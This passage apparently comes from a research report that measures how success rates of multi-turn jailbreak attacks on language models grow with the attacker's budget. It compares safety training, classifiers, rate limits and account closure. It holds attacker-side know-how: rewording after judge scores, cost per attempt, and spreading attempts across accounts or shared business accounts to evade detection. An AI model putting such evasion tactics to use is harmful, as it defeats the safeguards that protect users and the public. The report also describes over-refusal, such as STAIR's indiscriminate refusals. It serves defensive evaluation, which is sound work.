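The newer recipes seem to avoid most of the over-refusal. The model from Miah's team fully answered 93.0% of the PHTest prompts, compared with 93.2% for the original model. The XGuard-Train model fully answered 83.3%, Red Queen Guard 71.1% and STAIR 44.1%, so STAIR's low attack success rates are partly due to indiscriminate refusal. On four of five general tests, the Miah team's model scored within two points of the original, and on the fifth it scored almost seven points higher. The main overhead was the hidden assessment, which averaged about 250 tokens per turn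 in ordinary conversations and 520 under attack. RASA-MT raised OLMoE's refusals of harmless prompts from 17% to 19%.

### Why one budget is not enough

A success rate at one attack budget doesn't determine the rates at other budgets. For example, the success rate under X-Teaming reportedly fell from 80.5% to 22.6% after training. We treat the standard search as ten independent attempts per request and assume that, before training, the requests' chances of success followed a Beta distribution with an exponent of 1. The table shows three possible effects of training that all produce 22.6% at ten attempts.

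| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 29% | 80.5% | 98% | 99.8% |
| After training, exponent still 1 | 3% | 22.6% | 74% | 97% |
| After training, exponent 0.2 | 4% | 22.6% | 48% | 67% |
| After training, 77.4% of requests unbreakable and the rest always broken | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% | 22.6% |

If the exponent is still 1, training has only shifted the curve, and an attacker needs about 140 attempts per request to get back to 80.5%. If the exponent is 0.2, the attacker needs about 13,600. In the last case, no number of attempts is enough. A test that stops at ten attempts can't distinguish these models, although the first offers little protection against a patient attacker. The exponent before training is just as uncertain, since the 80.5% is also a single point.

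Testing more attacks doesn't solve this problem, because each attack adds one point from a different curve. An average over attacks also doesn't show how many requests an attacker could break by trying them all. The seven success rates against the new defence range from 1.7% to 21.7%. If the other six attacks broke only requests that Chain of Attack also broke, someone using all seven would break 21.7% of requests. If success on one attack were independent of success on the others, the figure would be about 68%. If the attacks broke almost entirely different requests, it could even be 100%, because the seven rates add up to just over that. The true figure is probably between 21.7% and 68%, since requests that resist one attack tend to resist others.

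## Multi-turn-trained models against larger searches

A model fine-tuned on SafeMTData resists some multi-turn attacks well, but X-Teaming, which holds up to ten conversations per request, almost always succeeds against it. The larger budget may explain this, but X-Teaming may also be a better attack. The published results partly separate these explanations, and one set of experiments compares the same models before and after training as the number of attempts grows.

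### Three attacks on one trained model

Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on SafeMTData and compared it with the original on HarmBench's test set.

| Attack | Original | After SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 60.0% | 12.0% |
| ActorBreaker | 79.0% | 21.4% |
| X-Teaming | 85.5% | 91.8% |

Crescendo's success rate fell even more sharply than ActorBreaker's, although ActorBreaker, not Crescendo, generated the dialogues in SafeMTData. X-Teaming's absence from the training data therefore can't be the only reason it succeeds.

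There is no sign that the training protected the model against X-Teaming, but it probably didn't make the model more vulnerable either. The trained model did no better than the original in any of the six categories of harm, and successful attacks needed an average of 2.4 plans on it, compared with 2.7 on the original. The attack success rate rose from 85.5% to 91.8%, but that is a difference of ten requests out of 159, which chance could produce.

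These averages also allow a rough estimate of how often a single conversation succeeds. If they count plans up to the first success, fitting a Beta distribution to them and to the success rates at ten plans gives a one-plan success rate of about 45% on the trained model and 37% on the original. The second estimate is plausible, since *Not All Turns Matter* (He et al.) reports 38.4% for one X-Teaming attempt on the similar Llama-3.1-8B. A single X-Teaming conversation therefore seems to beat the trained model more often than the whole ActorBreaker attack does. X-Teaming's method explains part of the gap between the two attacks, and its extra conversations explain the rest.

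### Plans, turns and rewrites

Rahman and colleagues also varied X-Teaming's budget against the SafeMTData model, using HarmBench's validation set. Here, a "rewrite" is a retry in which X-Teaming rewords its message.

| Plans | Turns | Rewrites per step | Success rate | Requests broken, if 41 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0 | 19.5% | 8 |
| 10 | 7 | 0 | 70.7% | 29 |
| 10 | 8 | 0 | 92.7% | 38 |
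| 10 | 10 | 0 | 87.8% | 36 |
| 40 | 7 | 0 | 97.6% | 40 |
| 50 | 7 | 0 | 97.6% | 40 |
| 10 | 7 | 1 | 92.7% | 38 |
| 10 | 7 | 2 | 97.6% | 40 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 90.2% | 37 |
| 10 | 7 | 4 | 90.2% or 95.1% | 37 or 39 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 78.0% | 32 |

The paper doesn't give the size of the validation set, but every percentage matches a whole number of requests out of 41. HarmBench has 200 direct requests and 159 of them are in the test set, which also leaves 41. With 41 requests, the 95% interval is about 56% to 82% for the 70.7% figure and 87% to 99.6% for the 97.6% figure.

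If every plan had the same independent chance of success on every request, a success rate of 70.7% with ten plans would imply 11.6% per plan and 99.3% with 40 plans. In the actual results, one request remained unbroken with 40 plans, and even under these assumptions at least one would survive about a quarter of the time. The results therefore show no clear sign of the hard requests that slow best-of-N sampling, but they don't rule them out. The fall from 12 unbroken requests to one corresponds to an exponent of about 1.8, but if two had survived it would have been 1.3.

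Rahman and colleagues found no improvement at 50 plans and infer that more plans stop helping beyond some point. That result is weak evidence for a plateau because only one request was left to break. If each plan had a 5% chance of breaking it, all ten additional plans would still fail 60% of the time.

The effect of longer conversations is also uncertain. Moving from seven turns to eight apparently let the attack succeed on nine more requests, while moving from eight to ten lost two. Rahman and colleagues suggest that long conversations dilute the context, but chance could explain a loss of two requests. The jump at eight turns is harder to explain, but may partly reflect variation between runs. The paper also gives two different success rates for the same settings (ten plans, seven turns and four rewrites).

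Rewriting improved the attack without raising the maximum number of calls, because each rewrite uses one of the seven turns. Allowing one rewrite per step raised the success rate from 70.7% to 92.7%, with at most 70 calls per request. Using 40 plans instead, without rewriting, raised the rate from 70.7% to 97.6% but allowed up to 280 calls. An attacker facing this model could gain nearly as much by rewriting in response to the judge's scores as by holding four times as many conversations.

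Rahman and colleagues did not run the same series on the original Llama-3-8B, so their ablation shows that success against a SafeMTData model grows quickly with budget, but not whether training changed the exponent. Comparing the two models under their largest search doesn't answer this either, because that search, with 50 plans, ten turns and five rewrites, succeeded on all or nearly all of the validation requests for both.

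### A larger search against XGuard-Train

The text of the same paper also reports a success rate of only 49.1% for X-Teaming against a different SafeMTData model. That model is Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned on a mixture of SafeMTData and general instruction data, whereas the 91.8% above is for Llama-3-8B-Instruct fine-tuned on SafeMTData.

The 91.8% comes from the standard search, and the 49.1% probably does too, though the paper doesn't specify this. Its results table gives 93.7% for the largest search. The paper calculates averages from both that figure and the 49.1%, which suggests they are separate measurements rather than a misprint. The XGuard-Train model also has two figures. If the lower figure for each model comes from the standard search, the results form a short budget curve.

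| Training data for Llama-3.1-8B | Standard search | Largest search |
|---|---|---|
| General instruction data only | 80.5% | not reported |
| With SafeMTData | 49.1% | 93.7% |
| With XGuard-Train | 22.6% | 52.2% |

On this reading, the larger search more than cancelled the benefit that SafeMTData gave at the standard budget. A change of level could produce this result. If the exponent was 1 before and after training, the fall from 80.5% to 49.1% means that training divided θ, each plan's chance of success, by about four. Five times as many plans should then raise the success rate to about 83%. The measured 93.7% is higher, perhaps because the largest search also allowed longer conversations and an extra rewrite.

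The model trained on XGuard-Train held up better, but the attack success rate against it still more than doubled, from 22.6% to 52.2%. This rules out the possibility that training makes 77.4% of requests unbreakable and leaves the rest always breakable, since the rate would then have stayed at 22.6%. With 50 plans, an exponent of 1 would give about 59% and an exponent of 0.2 about 41%. The measured rate lies between them, though the longer conversations may have raised it. Neither dataset has a control curve, because there is no result for the largest search on the model trained only on general data.

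Judging errors could account for some of the growth. GPT-4o guided the attack and also judged whether it had succeeded, and the largest search can produce up to 500 replies per request, compared with 70 in the standard one. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per reply, these errors alone would produce a success rate of 7% after 70 replies and 39% after 500.

### A stronger attacker with the same budget

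He et al. test a better attack more cleanly, because they kept the budget at one conversation of up to five turns. They used reinforcement learning to train a small attacking model (3 billion parameters), rewarding it for harmful replies from the target. They then compared it with two other multi-turn attacks, ActorBreaker and MUSE-A, on Qwen2.5-7B before and after that model was trained on SafeMTData.

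| Attack | Original | After SafeMTData |
|---|---|---|
| ActorBreaker | 47.2% | 3.1% |
| MUSE-A | 51.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained attacker | 87.8% | 28.3% |

Against the SafeMTData model, the trained attacker succeeded nine times as often as ActorBreaker without any extra attempts. A developer who saw only ActorBreaker's 3.1% success rate would badly underestimate the risk from one conversation.

The training still reduced this attacker's odds of success by a factor of about 18, compared with 28 for ActorBreaker and 10 for MUSE-A. The contrast with X-Teaming, whose success rate rose slightly on the SafeMTData version of Llama-3-8B, may come from differences in models and training runs as well as budgets.

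At a success rate of 28.3% per conversation, an attacker could also gain a lot by restarting. If the chance were the same on every request, at least one of ten independent conversations would succeed 96% of the time. But ten conversations would add little if training had made the attack fail every time on most requests and left the rest easy. He and colleagues plotted success against calls and turn limits only for models without this training, so their results don't show which case is closer to the truth.

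Song and colleagues' tests of prewritten attack scripts have a similar gap. X-Boundary, which also trains on SafeMTData, held the scripts' success rate to 18.1% on Llama-3.1-8B, but each script got only one try. Song and colleagues reported success over repeated tries for the ordinary model but not for X-Boundary.

### Attacker effort per success

Miah and colleagues tried to capture the attacker's budget in a single number. They divide the average effort per request by the attack success rate, which gives the effort per success, including effort spent on requests that never broke:

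effort per success = (average effort per request) / ASR.

Their index is this quantity for a defended model divided by the same quantity for the undefended one, so an index of 3 means that each success takes three times as much effort. The unit of effort is conversation turns for X-Teaming and Crescendo, attempts for ActorBreaker and Foot-in-the-Door, search iterations for Chain of Attack and AMA, and reformulations for ICON.

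The table covers seven attacks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Self-Reminder adds safety instructions to the prompt, LLaMA Guard 3 screens replies, and NBF filters out turns that seem to lead the conversation somewhere unsafe. The last two columns show the paper's defence before and after reinforcement learning.

| Attack | Self-Reminder | LLaMA Guard 3 | XGuard-Train | Red Queen Guard | NBF | STAIR | New defence, fine-tuning only | New defence, full training |
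|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-Teaming | 1.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 6.4 |
| Crescendo | 3.7 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 5.2 |
| ActorBreaker | 4.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 | 11.9 |
| Chain of Attack | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 1.1 | 4.6 | 5.1 | 11.5 |
| ICON | 2.0 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.1 | 31.3 | 1.6 | 82.9 | 121.9 |
| Foot-in-the-Door | 2.9 | 4.8 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
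| AMA | 2.3 | 1.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 2.9 | 1.8 | 3.1 |

XGuard-Train raised the effort per success by a factor of 1.6 to 3.1, an increase an automated attacker could easily manage. The new defence raised it more than any other did on six of the seven attacks, but on attacks other than ICON the factor was only 3 to 12. The ICON factor of 121.9 is based on two successes in 120 requests, and a third success would have lowered it to about 81.

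Most of the information in the index is already in the success rates. Under X-Teaming, the new defence cut the success rate by a factor of 4.4 and raised the effort per request by a factor of 1.5, which together give 6.4. Under Crescendo, the fall in the success rate accounts for the whole index.

If all requests have the same θ, attempts are independent, and the attacker stops at the first success, then the average number of attempts per success is 1/θ, whatever the maximum. The index then equals the factor by which training divided θ. When requests differ, this average also depends on the maximum, because a larger one lets the attacker make more attempts at the hardest requests. The index at a single maximum is therefore not enough to distinguish a change of level from a change of exponent or a plateau.

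The same calculation gives an index of 0.75 for Rahman and colleagues' Llama-3-8B results, assuming every failed attack used all ten plans. On that assumption, X-Teaming used about 4.4 plans per success on the original model and 3.3 on the SafeMTData model.

### Repeated attempts before and after training

Miah and colleagues also measured attack success at several budgets, on the same models with and without their training. They used AutoDAN-Turbo, an attack that develops its own jailbreak strategies and makes each attempt in a single prompt. They allowed up to ten attempts at each of 120 requests.

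The "calculated" rows below show what would happen if training divided every θ by the same number. The calculation starts from a Beta distribution that matches the original model's success rates to within about three percentage points.

| Model | 3 attempts | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, original | 67.5% | 81.7% | 90.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 11.7% | 21.7% | 38.3% |
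| Calculated, every θ divided by 7 | 14% | 22% | 38% |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 68.3% | 80.8% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 5.8% | 10.0% | 16.7% |
| Calculated, every θ divided by 16 | 6% | 10% | 18% |

A change in level alone closely fits the results for both trained models. If that fully explains the results, an attacker would need about 75 attempts per request to get back to a 90.8% success rate on Llama.

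The average number of attempts rose from 3.5 to 8.0 on Llama and from 3.4 to 9.2 on Qwen. These averages seem to count a failure as ten attempts, so they understate how many attempts it would take to break the trained models. Dividing the averages by the success rates gives an index of 5.4 for Llama and 15.5 for Qwen, close to the factors in the table.

On Llama, training lowered the slope of the unbroken share between three and ten attempts, on logarithmic axes, from about 1.05 to 0.30. Dividing every θ by seven produces nearly the same slope, 0.27, because success curves are flatter at small budgets and the trained model at ten attempts is at an earlier point on the curve. The lower slope therefore doesn't show that training cut the exponent by more than two thirds, as a straight-line fit would suggest.

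The results rule out a pure plateau. If training had reduced θ to zero on some requests and left the others unchanged, the attack success rate on the trained model would be the same fraction of the original model's rate at every budget. On Llama, that fraction rose from 17% at three attempts to 42% at ten, and on Qwen it rose from 9% to 17%. Training could still have reduced θ to zero on some requests and lowered it on others, since 62% of the requests on Llama and 83% on Qwen had not succeeded when the test ended.

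Ten attempts are also too few to rule out a lower exponent. A Beta distribution with an exponent of 0.5 gives success rates of 16%, 23% and 35% for the trained Llama model. These are within about four percentage points of the measured rates and inside the margin of error. At 100 attempts, this distribution predicts a success rate of 74%, compared with 94% if every θ is divided by seven.

AutoDAN-Turbo uses single-prompt attacks, so these curves don't show how the trained models would respond to more restarts or deleted refusals. Miah and colleagues report success at one budget for each of the seven multi-turn attacks. Running those attacks with more conversations, on both the original and the trained model, would show whether the same pattern holds.

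## Limits on attempts outside the model

Most success curves measured so far come from researchers who could send as many prompts as they could pay for and whose accounts stayed open. An attacker using a commercial model also faces rate limits, filters around the model and the risk of losing the account, all of which affect how far along the curve the attacker gets.

### The price of an attempt

In 2024, Hughes and colleagues published the cost of their best-of-N sampling, including the judge that checked the replies. A run with 100 attempts cost $8.66 on GPT-4o, $13.52 on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and $34.28 on Gemini 1.5 Pro. They don't specify whether these figures cover one request or all 159, but either way an attempt on GPT-4o cost at most about 9 cents. The return on extra spending fell quickly. On GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on 49% of the requests after $9 of spending, 74% after $87 and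 89% after $866. On the cheapest targets, the judge accounted for 95% of the cost, which an attacker can avoid by reading the replies instead of using a judge.

Prices for a leading model in late 2026 are in the same range. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. An attempt with a 100-token request and a 500-token reply would cost about 2 cents, so 100 attempts would cost about $2 and 10,000 about $210. These costs would be higher with hidden reasoning and lower with short refusals.

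Conversations cost more per call because each call resends the history. With the same message lengths, X-Teaming's standard maximum of ten seven-turn conversations would cost about $2.50 per request, not counting the attacking model and the judge. If safety training divided every θ by ten, the attacker could compensate by spending about $25 per request, a price that would not stop anyone who badly wants an answer.

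Rate limits, which cap the number of calls per minute, slow a search without ending it. At 50 calls a minute, 10,000 attempts take 3 hours and 20 minutes.

### Classifiers around the model

Developers also run classifiers on the model's inputs and outputs. In its account of Claude Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories, from prohibited uses such as ransomware to benign ones such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block the two most dangerous categories. They also block part of the third as a safety margin. A wider margin catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless work.

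Developers usually report the strength of such classifiers in hours of human attack. SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty on Fable 5's classifiers ran for over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak (a single technique that works on most requests in a domain). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes three outside tests of the model's cybersecurity safeguards.

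| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with essential help from a weaker model |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 prompts | Nothing an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan | Automated attacker on 200 chat queries | Useful information on two, neither from the clearly harmful half |

These are good results, but they can't be placed on a success curve because the first two testers give total requests, not attempts per task. A script sending 50 calls a minute would reach Trajectory Labs' total of 6,500 requests in a little over two hours.

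One of Anthropic's internal tests resembles the searches in earlier sections more closely. An attacking model gets 400 calls to the target, learns when a classifier has blocked it, and can rewind the conversation to an earlier point. Each task has a goal that a program can check, such as encrypting a directory, which avoids most of the problems with judges. Over eight runs per model, Anthropic found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

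A classifier's block rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happens when an attacker tries again. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that a new classifier blocks one known jailbreak technique in over 99% of cases. If each new variation has an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 100 variations has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. If the developer treats blocks as evidence of misuse and closes the account after 20 of them, that chance falls to about 18%.

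### Counting accounts instead of prompts

Developers do look for such evidence. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan pairs the classifiers that block requests in real time with more powerful ones that search for jailbreak attempts afterwards. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and can act against the account, according to its description of its safeguards. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reports that Anthropic keeps Fable 5 data for 30 days, partly to catch abuse spread over many requests.

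Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability θ = 0.1% and, independently, gets the account closed with probability c = 2%. An account lasts about 50 attempts. The chance that it produces a success before it closes, counting a success on the final attempt, is

θ / (θ + c − θc) = 0.001 / 0.02098 ≈ 4.8%.

The attacker still needs 1,000 attempts per success on average, just as without detection, but now also needs about 21 accounts.

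| Success per attempt | Closure per attempt | Success per account | Accounts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 4.8% | 21 |
| 0.01% | 2% | 0.5% | 201 |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.5% | 201 |
| 5% | 2% | 72% | 1.4 |

Making detection ten times as likely helps about as much as dividing θ by ten. The last row shows that detection does little when attacks succeed easily, because the attacker usually gets the answer before the account is closed.

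Closing accounts also raises the price of each attempt. If a new account costs the attacker $20 in fees and effort, a 2% risk of closure per attempt adds an average of 40 cents, about 20 times the price of the tokens in the Fable 5.2 example. The exponent does not change. The attacker gets about 50 attempts per account, so success follows the same power law whether it is plotted against accounts or attempts. But closure can make attempts so expensive that the attacker stops early.

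A constant 2% risk of account closure is a simplification. The risk probably rises during a best-of-N attack, because a thousand scrambled copies of one request are much easier to spot than a single odd message. An adaptive attack that needs only ten calls leaves less evidence. An attacker can also spread attempts over many accounts to keep each one below the threshold, and the developer then has to work out that the accounts belong to the same person.

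### Shared accounts and false alarms

Many people use a model through someone else's product, such as a customer service app. The model's developer may see only one business account with thousands of users behind it, and closing that account would cut them all off. If the business doesn't pass on which user sent which message, an attacker can hide among the other users, and the developer has to rely on the business to ban the attacker's login. Anthropic also gives some vetted organisations versions with fewer restrictions for biology or security work. A stolen or misused account of this kind is more useful to an attacker than many ordinary ones.

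False alarms limit how strict a developer can be with everyone else. Suppose a harmless request has a 0.01% chance of triggering a flag, and one flag closes the account. Someone who sends 1,000 requests in a month has a 9.5% chance of losing the account in that time. If the developer waits for three flags, that chance falls to about 0.02%, but the attacker in the first example now succeeds on 14% of accounts instead of 5%. The trade-off is worse for people whose ordinary work looks suspicious, such as security testers, because their false flags come in clusters.

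Claude Fable 5 shows how much a cautious classifier can get in users' way, even when it only blocks requests or passes them to an older model. At least 95% of sessions ran without such a fallback, according to SecurityWeek, but fallbacks were more common in some subjects. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that one independent tester saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of tasks, mostly science questions, and that another recorded refusals on nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. In August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), but it kept the blocks on dual-use work such as virology.

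### What developers report by number of attempts

The developers' figures for success at several attempt counts are mostly for prompt injection, where the attacker is not the account holder, so closing the account would punish the victim. The attacker can also try a thousand accounts once each by sending one email with hidden instructions to a thousand people. The prompt injection figures don't measure jailbreak resistance, but they show how a developer's safeguards perform under repeated attacks.

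On a benchmark run by the security firm Gray Swan, Anthropic gives the following success rates.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash had the best result at 15 attempts among other developers' models, at 9.2%, and most fell between 24% and 53%. The Opus 5 figures are about twice those Anthropic published earlier for the same model. The benchmark has since gained 670 attacks and nine scenarios, so the scores depend on the attack collection as well as the model. Fable 5.1's row is based on five successes in about 7,100 tries, far too few to estimate an exponent.

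A second test allowed 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Gray Swan had trained its automated attacker on those same scenarios, a large advantage that real attackers seldom have. The table shows results with and without probes, which inspect incoming material for planted instructions. All four models had their reasoning mode on.

| Model | Attempts, no probes | Scenarios, no probes | Attempts, probes | Scenarios, probes |
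|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 | 12.8% | 36 of 40 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 | 34.1% | 39 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 | 18.2% | 40 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 | 15.8% | 35 of 40 |

On Opus 5, the probes cut the success rate of single attempts fivefold but did not prevent any scenario from being broken. Reporting only one of these results would make the defence seem either strong or useless. Against an older, weaker version of the attacker, the probes made more difference at 200 attempts, reducing the number of broken scenarios on Fable 5.1 from 31 to 18. In that test, 2.05% of attempts got past the probes. If that rate had been the same for every scenario, 39 would have been broken, so difficulty again varied widely between scenarios.

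The Fable 5.1 results also show one safeguard weakening another. In the newer test, Fable 5.1's cybersecurity classifier sent about 64% of requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Every successful attack came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

The safeguards held up better in other settings. Fable 5.1 resisted the attack in all 110 browser scenarios with the strongest set switched on, and in 100 without that set, but the test used attacks developed against an older model. VentureBeat reports that the success rate of attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface was 57.1% after 200 attempts with safeguards, down from 78.6% without them. Few developers publish this much. VentureBeat notes in a later article that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 has a single robustness score for attacks the company already knew.

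Anthropic's tests of long conversations are closer to multi-turn jailbreaks, but they don't count attempts. Another Claude model plays a user who tries to steer the conversation towards harm. In child safety scenarios, Fable 5.1 behaved appropriately throughout 84% of conversations when called directly by a program, and 100% on Anthropic's website, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Someone calling the model from a program can leave those instructions out. In tests on influence operations, Anthropic ran ten conversations for each of 16 scenarios, but it reports the share of all conversations that went well. The share of scenarios in which at least one of the ten went badly would be more informative about an attacker who restarts.

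### Limits against exponents

These outside limits arguably matter more than the exponent. In the earlier Beta example, an attacker with 10,000 attempts succeeds 96% of the time. Halving the exponent from 0.4 to 0.2 lowers that rate to 83%, while limiting the attacker to ten attempts lowers it to 41%. Doing both lowers it only slightly further, to 33%. A developer can also adjust a classifier or a closure rule without retraining the model.

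This argument holds only if the limit can be enforced and θ is already small. The limit won't hold if accounts are cheap or hard to link. θ has to be small because an attacker who succeeds on 5% of attempts rarely needs a second account. Safety training keeps θ small, so the two kinds of defence depend on each other.

Providers can't enforce limits on attempts against downloadable models. Anyone who has the weights can run them without an account, a rate limit or a classifier, and the developer can't add these later. For instance, no provider could have stopped Biroli's 10,000-attempt run on Qwen2.5-3B. Only the model's safety training can hinder such a search, and its protection is limited because someone with the weights can also fine-tune the refusals away.
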